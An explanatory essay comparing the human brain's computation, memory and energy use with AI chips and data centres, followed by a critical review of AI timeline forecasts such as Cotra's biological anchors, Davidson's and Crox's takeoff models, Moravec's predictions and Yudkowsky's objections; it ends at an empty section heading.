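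If 150 people use the model at once, the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to all 150 conversations. In this simplified case, at about that number of users, the limit becomes how fast the chip can do arithmetic rather than how fast it can read memory. The threshold is less clear-cut in real systems, because each conversation also uses its own memory and large models must be spread over several chips.

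Training keeps chips busier than serving a single user does, but they still wait for data from memory and from one another. If the cluster of 200,000 chips sustained 40% of its peak speed, it would equal 80,000 brains at the central estimate instead of 200,000. Achieved speed is the fairer figure because the brain estimate is also meant to cover the work a brain actually does, not the most it could do if all its neurons fired as fast as possible.

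The figure of 200 will also soon be out of date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make running models about three times more efficient each year. If that continues, a model with the same abilities will need about a ninth as many operations in two years, and the brain's apparent lead will be nine times as large even though the model is no less capable.

### Why a parameter is not a synapse

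The largest models have about 10^12 parameters, and a human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. If a parameter were the same thing as a synapse, the models would be 100 to 1,000 times smaller than a brain.

One way to improve on this count is to compare the information stored. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, uses an estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse, based on how much synapses vary in size. Multiplying this by the number of synapses gives 59 to 590 terabytes. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, so the gap shrinks to between 30 and 300 times. At 4 bits each, they take up half a terabyte, and the gap grows to between about 120 and 1,200 times. The model would be nearly the same in both cases, so bits are not a reliable measure of how much knowledge a network holds either.

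The 4.7 bits also leave out much of what a synapse does. A synapse releases its chemicals with a certain probability, so the same incoming pulse may or may not have an effect. Its strength changes over fractions of a second with recent use, and over longer periods in response to calcium and other chemical signals. The receiving neuron's branches combine signals in ways that depend on where and when they arrive. A parameter is a fixed number by which the network multiplies an input, so reproducing everything one synapse does might take many parameters.

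But there are also reasons to count a synapse as less than a parameter. A synapse connects only two particular cells, while a network uses the same parameter for every token and every user. At 50 tokens a second, a network uses an always-active parameter 50 times a second for each conversation. Neurons in the human brain fire only about 0.7 times a second on average, so a typical synapse receives a signal about 70 times less often than that. Developers can also copy a parameter exactly to a million machines, which nobody can do with a synapse.

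Many synapses also help to control breathing, keep a person upright and process touch, none of which a chatbot has to do. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Leaving them all out of the comparison would be wrong, because the cerebellum also contributes to language and thought. Similarly, people use visual areas of the brain to imagine shapes as well as to see. Researchers have no accepted method for separating the tissue that runs the body from the tissue used for thought.

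### Energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts and an H100 on up to 700. At the central estimate, one chip matches one brain, so it uses 35 times as much power for the same number of operations. At the low estimate, the chip does the work of 100 brains at 7 watts each, which makes it nearly three times as efficient as the brain. At the high estimate, matching one brain takes 100 chips and 70,000 watts, 3,500 times what the brain uses.

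A chip also needs a computer around it. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 1,200 watts for that newer chip alone and 1,900 watts with the supporting equipment included. For the same reason, one could count the power used by the whole body, about 100 watts, because the body feeds and cools the brain.

A data centre makes the choice of quantity matter even more. NVIDIA publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips:

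| Quantity | The site | One human brain | Brains equalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations | 2 × 10^21 per second | 10^15 per second | 2 million |
| 16-bit operations | 1.6 × 10^20 per second | 10^15 per second | 160,000 |
| Chip memory against synaptic storage | 12,000 terabytes | 59 to 590 terabytes | 20 to 200 |
| Power | 100 megawatts | 20 watts | 5 million |

In the last row, which compares power use, a higher number is worse for the machine. The site uses as much power as 5 million brains, but it equals only 2 million brains in 4-bit arithmetic and can hold the synaptic information of at most 200. The memory figure is so much lower because the chips have little memory and compensate by reading it very fast.

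Power is a rate, so it doesn't show how much useful work gets done. Olin-Ammentorp therefore compared the energy that brains and language models use per word. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 20 × 60 ÷ 200 = 6 joules per word. Using published measurements of 12 language models on NVIDIA chips, and counting two tokens per word, he found that the models used clearly less. English text averages nearer 1.3 tokens per word, so his conversion overestimated the models' energy use.

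He also estimated how many synaptic operations the brain performs per joule, counting each signal that crosses a synapse as one operation. If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each carrying 0.7 signals a second, and uses 20 watts, it performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 accelerators in a survey he used fell below the lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded it. He thinks the remaining gap may close within a decade.

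A more recent chip, NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, already falls within his range. NVIDIA lists its peak as 15 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second on up to 1,400 watts, or 10.7 trillion per joule. Chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Counting the pair as one, for a fair comparison with one synaptic signal, gives about 5.4 trillion per joule. This figure assumes peak speed and excludes the power used by the rest of the computer.

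Olin-Ammentorp has reservations about his own figures. He calls it reductive to equate a synapse's chemical signalling with one multiplication, and he notes that counting per word assumes that language is a good measure of thought. He attributes all 20 watts of the brain's power to speech, arguing that a living brain can't switch off its other functions, such as seeing, hearing and regulating the body. Attributing only a tenth of the power to speech would give 0.6 joules per word, and the brain might then use less energy per word than the machines.

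His main reservation is that the models' efficiency depends on batching, which means processing many requests together. He describes the energy per token roughly as:

E(b) ≈ (m × b + k) ÷ b

Here b is the number of requests in a batch, m is the energy each request adds per token, and k is the fixed energy needed to move the parameters through memory. With invented values of 60 joules for k and 1 joule for m, a request processed alone uses 61 joules per token, while 60 requests processed together use 2 joules per token each. A brain uses its 20 watts on one stream of experience and still responds quickly. A household robot would also have to handle one stream and respond quickly, so the low energy use per word in a data centre is a poor guide to how much energy the robot's brain would need.

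He adds that machines use far more energy for learning. By his estimate, training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years. But developers can copy the trained model using almost no energy, whereas every person has to spend those years learning.

The comparison per word also depends on how much thought goes into each word. A novelist who writes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day spends 576 joules of brain energy on each, nearly a hundred times the figure for speech. A reasoning model that generates 10,000 tokens before giving a 100-word answer also uses many times more energy per visible word. It would be better to compare the energy needed to finish the same task equally well, including failed attempts and checking the result.

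### Lawrence's ratio of computing to communicating

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, compares how much a system computes with how much it can communicate. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, calls this ratio the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication rate

A desktop computer of the time did about 10^10 FLOP/s and could send about 10^9 bits per second, so its factor was 10. For a person, Lawrence used 10^18 FLOP/s, an estimate of what a full simulation of the brain would need, and 100 bits per second for speaking or reading, which gives a factor of 10^16. People can therefore share only a tiny part of what goes on in their heads, and he argues that they make up for it by modelling one another. For example, someone who comes home to a grieving partner and silently makes their favourite hot drink communicates a lot while sending very little information.

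Lawrence later expressed the ratio as a length of time. His course notes, *R255*, put the brain at 1.6 × 10^19 calculations per second and speech at 2,000 bits per minute. If each calculation counts as one bit, a person would need 15 billion years to communicate one second of thought, and a computer would need a few minutes. The table Lawrence (2026) used for a July talk gives 5 billion years, but the inputs in the notes support 15 billion. With the central brain estimate of 10^15 calculations per second, the person's time falls to about a million years.

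Both parts of the human ratio are uncertain. Lawrence says that the brain's computing power is hard to estimate, and a full simulation could take far more computation than the brain's tasks require. For communication, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages. It also cites a contested estimate by Zheng and Meister of 10 bits per second for human behaviour in general. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this lower rate counts only choices that affect the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. Estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 for the brain's computing power and 10 to 100 bits per second for communication give ratios from 10^11 to 10^16.

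The machine's ratio varies just as much with the channel. An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes per second to neighbouring chips, which gives a ratio of about 275. A language model in a chat produces perhaps 450 bits per second, using Lawrence's figure of 12 bits per word. If it uses 4.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, its ratio is about 10^10, a tenth of the lowest human ratio. So a chatbot talking to a person is nearly as constrained as the person, but two copies of it can exchange files of parameters.

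The ratio helps explain that difference, but it doesn't measure intelligence. Lawrence's own example is Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor who could move only his left eyelid after a stroke and dictated a book by blinking, at about two minutes a word. His ratio rose to about 300 times that of an ordinary speaker, though he thought as fast as before.

### A checklist for headlines

These questions apply to any headline that claims a machine has matched the brain:

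1. Which quantity did the writer compare? A match in operations per second implies nothing about memory or energy.
2. Are both figures rates? A training run of 10^25 FLOP is a total. Divided by 10^15 FLOP/s, it comes to about 317 years of brain activity, not 10 billion brains.
3. Does the claim survive brain estimates of 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s? If not, it depends on the writer's choice of estimate.
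4. Is the machine's speed a peak or an achieved one, at how many bits, and does it assume sparsity?
5. Is the machine one chip, one conversation or a whole data centre, and how many users share it?
6. If the writer counts parameters, are they total or active, and does the argument treat each one as a synapse?
7. Does the energy figure include the rest of the computer and its cooling, and does it cover a second of running or a finished task?
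8. How old is the comparison? Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a two-year-old cost may be sixteen times too high.
9. Did anyone test the machine on a task that people do, or does the claim rest on hardware alone?

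## From a brain estimate to a training requirement and a date

A brain estimate is a rate, so it can't show how much total computation it would take to train a system with human abilities, or when anyone could afford that much. The best-known attempt to work this out is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that, with many copies running, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model could have weaknesses that people make up for, and it need not be superintelligent.

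Her method has five steps:

1. Choose biological quantities that might indicate how much computation it takes to produce a mind. These are the biological anchors.
2. Convert each anchor into a training requirement in FLOP, assuming the algorithms of 2020.
3. Give each anchor a weight, which is the probability that it is roughly right.
4. Project how much effective compute the largest training project could afford each year, given trends in spending, prices and algorithms.
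5. For each year, find the probability that the requirement is no higher than what the project could afford.

### From the brain to a training requirement

Three of the six anchors, with 65% of the weight between them, start from the brain's speed and assume that a transformative model would be a scaled-up version of the neural networks of 2020. The calculation is:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person takes in during one second (for text, three or four words). Cotra started from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied by ten because she expected 2020 designs to be somewhat less efficient than evolution's, which makes F about 10^16.

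D, the number of data points the model needs, depends on the model's size. Cotra estimated from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She assumed that the data requirement grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data.

H is the horizon length, or how much experience the model needs for each unit of feedback. A model that learns to predict the next word finds out after every word whether it was right. A model that learns to run a company may have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good. (METR's task time horizon is a different quantity, since it describes the tasks a finished system can do and not the feedback it had in training.)

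If H is 32 seconds and the model needs 3 × 10^13 data points, training takes 10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13, or about 10^31 FLOP, which is Cotra's median for short horizons. A horizon of a year is about a million times longer, so the same arithmetic gives 10^37 FLOP. Cotra, who multiplied whole probability distributions instead of single numbers, got a median of 10^38 FLOP.

She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Abilities such as learning a new profession may need long horizons, because evolution selected for those abilities over whole lifetimes. But a model may learn most of what it needs from quick feedback. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. Its excellent close combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

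In an example from Cotra, some share of the training data goes to the skills with the quickest feedback, the same share of what is left goes to the next quickest, and so on, over timescales from one second to 32 years. If the share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation.

### The other anchors and their weights

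The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, with a horizon of about five years. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact network. She found it more plausible to treat the genome as a hint about how much slow, long-horizon learning a larger network would need.

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all the nervous systems that led to humans. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and did 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 creatures alive at any time over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

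| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed, feedback about every 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, feedback about every 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
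| Long horizon | Brain's speed, feedback about every year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All ancestral nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | No estimate | 10% |

Later accounts don't always match these figures. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times higher than Cotra's multiplication gives. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives short horizons a weight of 15% and long horizons 20%, and its medians for both differ from hers by a factor of ten. Cotra's report is therefore the better source for checking claims about the anchors.

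Cotra says the weights are judgements. She thought it 80% likely that the long-horizon requirement or less compute would be enough, but could see how someone might put the chance at one in three. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly objected to the draft's "ecumenical" approach. Cotra's weighted mixture includes all the rival hypotheses, which suits someone who doesn't know which is right, but the final curve therefore reflects her opinions about the hypotheses as much as any measurement.

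In a simplified version of the last step, each anchor is a single number. If a project can afford the equivalent of 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, it has enough for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, so the probability is 5% + 20% = 25%. At 10^35 it also has enough for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, and the probability is 65%. Cotra spread each anchor over many factors of ten, so her probability rises smoothly from year to year. It is about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and reaches 50% in 2052. She rounded her overall median for transformative AI to 2050.

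### The lifetime anchor and Grok 4

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check against a real system. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

With Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the total is between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is 500 times the central figure and five times the highest total, but Grok 4 was neither transformative nor as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks.

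This refutes the simplest version of the claim, that current methods will suffice if developers use as much computation as a growing brain does. It is not evidence against the brain estimate itself, and it doesn't show that a lifetime's computation is too little for every possible method. People evidently manage with that much, although the lifetime figure leaves out the head start they get from evolution.

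Cotra's own version of the anchor is harder to refute, because she never expected 10^24 FLOP to be enough. GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had played for about 10,000 lifetimes. She also cited an informal comparison by Paul Christiano, in which human-made devices cost about a thousand to a hundred thousand times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. So she multiplied the anchor by a thousand, to 10^27 FLOP. She then ruled out the lowest values, because a company would probably have built a transformative model already if so little compute were enough, and this moved the median to about 10^28 FLOP.

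Grok 4's training used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of Cotra's median. But her requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, and Grok 4 had better ones. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, its training was equivalent to 3^5 × 5 × 10^26, or about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, twelve times her median. This makes the anchor less likely than it looked in 2020, when she gave it only 5%. It doesn't rule her version out, because half the probability lies above the median and she gave this anchor a long upper tail.

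### Why the date came out too late

In his retrospective, Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that more computing power would drive progress. He says her forecast of 2052 now looks too late because she and Tom Davidson, who later extended her work, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas it grew 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch AI's data. He draws on a report card by John Crox, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025).

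The effect is easy to calculate. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the middle of Cotra's range is about 10^35, so the distance is twelve orders of magnitude:

- At 3.6-fold a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, which gives 2042.
- At 10.7-fold a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years, which gives 2032.

The slower rate, 3.6-fold a year, gives 2042 rather than Cotra's 2052, which suggests that it is higher than the rate she assumed. In Epoch AI's summary of her forecast, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it nears 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and algorithms double in efficiency every two to three. Together these give growth of about 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32, or 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, and the date is 2050. Crox also gives 2.5 for Davidson's original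 settings, compared with about 12 for the measured rate. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth in physical computation, so he may have mistakenly used that figure as Cotra's assumed rate. If so, her forecast was further off than he says.

The largest error was about algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to grow about 30% each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200%, which means it triples. She relied mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown about AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years, because researchers can optimise for one benchmark more easily than for general ability. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

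Her adjustment accounts for only about a third of the error. Halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold gain each year, still far short of threefold. Alexander attributes the rest to AlexNet being an easy task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. That may not be the whole reason, since Genewein and colleagues put the gain on the same task at about threefold a year. Hernandez and Brown based their estimate on only six models. Nobody measures algorithmic efficiency directly. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold a year for recent systems, which would cut the twelve years to about nine.

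Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticized Cotra for using fixed values for these growth rates, which made her forecast look more certain than it was. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. The original report gave less than a 10% chance to the dates that many forecasters now think most likely.

Different growth rates can also move the date later. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, answered questions similar to some of Cotra's. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model without changing her anchors, and the median date moved to about 2090. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but they expected spending on the largest training run to double only every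 8.4 years. They also expected this spending to reach $35 million by 2024, but by Epoch AI's estimates it had already passed that figure in 2023.

### Davidson's model and Crox's correction

Cotra treated the rate of algorithmic progress as independent of AI's own contributions to research. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) added a feedback loop, in which AI systems that automate part of research speed up the development of their successors. His target is AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

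The model relates effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. Davidson's central estimate is that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. The last part goes quickly because AI helps with the later stages. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he forecast about three years to go from 20% of jobs to 100%. The original version of the model put full automation at about 2040.

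Crox made two changes, and the growth rate was only one of them:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios, with growth slowing in the central and conservative ones as training runs become too expensive. Full automation arrives in 2026 in the first scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the second, and in 2035 in the third, and the mean is 2030. Epoch AI's growth figures alone bring the date forward only to late 2034, though Alexander attributes the 2030 date entirely to them. The rest of the shift comes from cutting the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

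That cut is the weaker part of the argument. Crox assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and estimated that they had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. He then used Davidson's figure of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation to calculate how much more compute full automation would take. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. His conservative scenario assumes that the systems could automate only 1% of tasks and that full automation would take eight orders of magnitude more compute, which raises the requirement to 10^35 FLOP, 500 times the central figure.

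His central scenario can at least be compared with events. In it, AI can automate 10% or more of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% or more by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. OpenAI's report that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026 doesn't establish that AI is on that schedule, because the figure is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not a share of all research weighted by economic value.

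The fast growth behind the 2030 date also has limits. Crox expects energy to become a serious constraint at about 10^29 physical FLOP per training run, and data at about 10^30. A run of 10^29 FLOP is 200 times larger than Grok 4's 5 × 10^26, and at 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would reach it in about four years, in 2029. The measured rate therefore supports forecasts for the next few years much better than forecasts for the 2040s. If AI is still below human level in about 2030, growth will probably be slower from then on, so each remaining tenfold increase in training compute will take longer.

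### Whether the anchors were right or the errors cancelled

Alexander thinks that the growth rates caused nearly all of the error and that the anchors worked reasonably well, though he allows that this may have been luck. He says the highest and lowest anchors cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. They cancel because of how Cotra distributed her confidence. As the table shows, she put 35% on anchors that require less compute than the medium horizon and 35% on anchors that require more or on none of the anchors, so her median had to fall in the middle. The cancellation is therefore not evidence that the middle is correct.

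He also overstates the case when he says that the choice of horizon hardly matters over twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about seven years to cover at 10.7-fold growth a year and nearly 18 at the 2.5-fold growth she seems to have assumed. Fast growth has made the choice of anchor less important than it was in her forecast, but the choice could become important again if growth slows.

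One of his arguments mixes up two meanings of "horizon". He rules out the anchor with horizons of seconds because METR's tests show that AI can already do tasks that take people hours. But in Cotra's model the horizon describes the feedback during training. A system that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can nevertheless work for hours is evidence that short horizons go a long way. (Present systems also get feedback on longer pieces of work, so they don't fit the short-horizon anchor exactly.)

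*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes Alexander's verdict, arguing that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody has yet trained a transformative model, so neither side can check the requirement directly. The best available comparison is with Crox's estimate, which starts from what AI could do in 2024 rather than from the brain. Crox puts the requirement at 2 × 10^32 FLOP, assuming 2022 algorithms. With 2020 algorithms it would be about nine times higher, or 1.8 × 10^33 FLOP, which is a seventeenth of Cotra's medium-horizon median. Growth at the measured rate would cover a factor of 17 in little more than a year.

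That is close agreement for quantities this uncertain, but it isn't independent confirmation. Crox took the size of the remaining gap from Davidson, who built on Cotra's work and estimated it partly by comparing animal brains. The errors in growth didn't cancel, since the main ones all made the date later. Whether the requirement was also too high is still unknown.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the anchors are better used to set limits than to predict a date. Evolution produced human intelligence by a wasteful search, so the total computation it used is a plausible upper limit on what a deliberate search would need. This argument doesn't depend on the middle anchors being accurate, but it does assume that a brain's computation is a useful guide to a machine's, which Eliezer Yudkowsky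 denies. An upper limit also can't show that AI is far away, because the true requirement could be anywhere below it.

### What the current forecasts predict

Alexander describes the present range of opinion as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates mostly held by people who expect current methods to fail. Dates within that range often refer to different events:

| Forecast | Date or probability | Target |
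|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 50% by 2052 | Enough affordable compute to train one transformative model |
| Cotra's update, 2022 | Median of 2040 | Transformative AI |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 13% by 2070 | Cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change |
| The same superforecasters | 3.75% by 2070 | World output growing more than 15% in one year |
| Crox, 2025 | Mean of 2030 | AI able to do all the paid tasks of 2020 at competitive cost |
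| Opinion in 2026, according to Alexander | Late 2020s to 2040s | AGI |

The choice of target matters a great deal, as the same superforecasters gave one event more than three times the probability of the other. Cotra's 2052 is the estimated date when a developer could afford the computation, but the developer might still lack data, a suitable training environment or a reliable method. Crox's target allows a year to adapt the AI to each task. His model also leaves out the time organisations take to adopt the AI, so it could meet his target without changing the economy much for a while.

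None of these targets is superintelligence. A system that does every paid task as well as a professional would be AGI, which is still far below Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence. Davidson expects significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation. In Crox's version, the effective compute of the largest models grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, with about three-quarters of those orders of magnitude coming in the second year.

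This prediction depends on how much faster research goes when more researchers work on it. Crox keeps Davidson's value of 1.25, meaning that doubling the research effort on algorithms leads to 1.25 doublings in their efficiency. Once AI does the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so one doubling leads to 1.25 more, then to 1.56, and progress accelerates. If the value were 0.8, one doubling would lead to 0.8 more, then to 0.64, and the series would add up to five doublings, a 32-fold gain in efficiency.

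Epoch AI's research supports values around 1.25, but that evidence comes from a period when humans did the work of improving AI. Crox's model also assumes that developers can build each new algorithm into their best system immediately, although training a large model takes months. Genewein and colleagues note that in real systems this kind of accelerating growth usually runs into obstacles and levels off, and that nobody knows when that would happen in AI research. Two forecasters who both expect human-level AI in 2030 can therefore disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive.

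## Whether matching the brain's compute implies matching its abilities

Forecasts that start from a brain estimate depend on an argument of this form:

1. The human brain performs a task with a certain amount of computation.
2. Machines will have that amount.
3. Therefore machines will perform the task.

Matching the brain's compute doesn't imply matching its abilities, because what a computer can do at a given speed depends on its program. A program can sort a million names by comparing every possible pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons, or by sorting small groups and merging them, which takes about 20 million. A computer that finishes in one second by merging would need about seven hours to compare every pair. An argument from compute to abilities therefore also requires the premise that someone will find an algorithm about as good as the brain's and a way to train it.

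### What the missing premise requires

People often defend this premise by pointing to evolution. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argued that since a mechanical process produced human intelligence, people can probably produce it too before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a problem evolution solved without extraordinary luck might still be extremely difficult for engineers, so confidence in engineers has to come from evidence about engineering. And if someone is already confident that engineers could solve even problems that were too hard for evolution, the appeal to evolution adds nothing. Computing power has not yet enabled researchers to fully reproduce even the behaviour of a worm with about 300 neurons from a map of its wiring.

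Training is a separate difficulty. Karnofsky notes that developers need to give an AI system a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which may be prohibitively hard to arrange. In the comments under another of his essays, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, one reader argues that money can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation could spend a tenth as much paying 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each for five years to build training tasks. Another reader replies that this works for familiar cases such as translated text because those are easy, and that nobody knows what data would teach the hardest work. Both have turned out to be partly right. AI companies do pay for practice environments, but agents still do worst at research when no program can score the result.

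### Moravec's dates

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec made the best-known forecasts of this kind. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he found in the early 1970s that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for simple stereo vision in real time, and even further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

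In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec estimated that computers fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of a million. He thought electronics could close the gap in ten years and make human equivalence possible "perhaps by the next decade". His 1988 book *Mind Children* moved the date to about 2010. There he used the retina, whose computations scientists understand unusually well, to estimate that the whole brain performs 10^13 operations per second.

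Ten years later his figure was ten times higher. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, puts the retina's detection of edges and motion at 10^9 computer instructions per second and multiplies by 100,000 because the brain is that much larger:

10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second

This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation for its size as the retina does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a paper from the same year, he predicted that cheap machines would have such hardware in the 2020s. He expected AI to follow because its performance had tended to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers.

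The economist Robin Hanson and Moravec discussed whether progress in AI depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer (Hanson and Moravec 1998). If it did, Hanson said, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others would speed up AI. That sounds wrong, because somebody also has to discover what to run on the supercomputers. Moravec blamed earlier failures on researchers who had imitated only conscious reasoning. Most human intelligence, he argued, is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second. His argument explains why slow computers would fail without showing that fast ones would succeed.

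Moravec's 1988 forecast is an unusually clear case of hardware arriving without the matching ability. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010. They probably did so in the early 2000s, since they passed ten times that speed between 2004 and 2008, yet no machine in 2010 came close to human-level intelligence. Bostrom's 1998 forecast of the same type has not failed yet, since he argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, which ends in 2033.

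### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote it as a dialogue with imagined versions of Moravec and of Open Philanthropy, which had published Cotra's report the year before. He mainly argues that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is almost no guide to the amount an AI system will need.

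Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see this comparison is useless because they know how differently bodies and chips use energy. He thinks they would reject the comparison based on computation just as quickly if they knew how brains and the first AGI used computation.

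In his account, three things determine when AGI becomes possible, and one can write them as a condition:

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Whether researchers can build a mind by a given year depends on how much computation is available and how much they would need, given what they know by then about building minds. Moravec had a good graph of the available computation, but nobody has a good graph of researchers' knowledge, and nobody knows how much computation they would need. The brain provides a single data point about how much computation evolution needed with its own methods.

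Suppose that H grows tenfold every five years and that R starts out a million times higher. If no discoveries lower R, H reaches it in 30 years. If discoveries also cut R tenfold every five years, H reaches it in 15 years. If R starts only a thousand times higher and falls at the same rate, H reaches it in seven and a half years. Even a perfect forecast of hardware therefore isn't enough to predict the date, which also depends on how high R starts and how fast it falls.

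Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms will halve the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that developers will look for different methods, not just make the same ones more efficient. He estimates that her rate implies the methods of 2006 could match any AI result of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation. But in 2006 researchers had no standard way to get better results from much more computation. Widening networks helped little, and deeper ones didn't work. The 2007 winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because its makers couldn't do better by training one huge network. Epoch AI later measured a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, which would raise the factor from 50 to about 14 million, but even that much extra computation wouldn't help a method that had stopped improving with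 more of it.

He also counts Cotra's report among a long line of failed forecasts, including the date of 2020 he proposed as a teenager. He cites Platt's law, the half-joking rule that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, and notes that Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050. Karnofsky replies that past forecasts don't fit the rule closely. A reader who ran the regression agreed, but found a median of 25 years after arbitrarily dropping every prediction beyond 2100. Such a pattern is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust their assumptions until the date looks reasonable, but it doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

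### Karnofsky's soft upper bound

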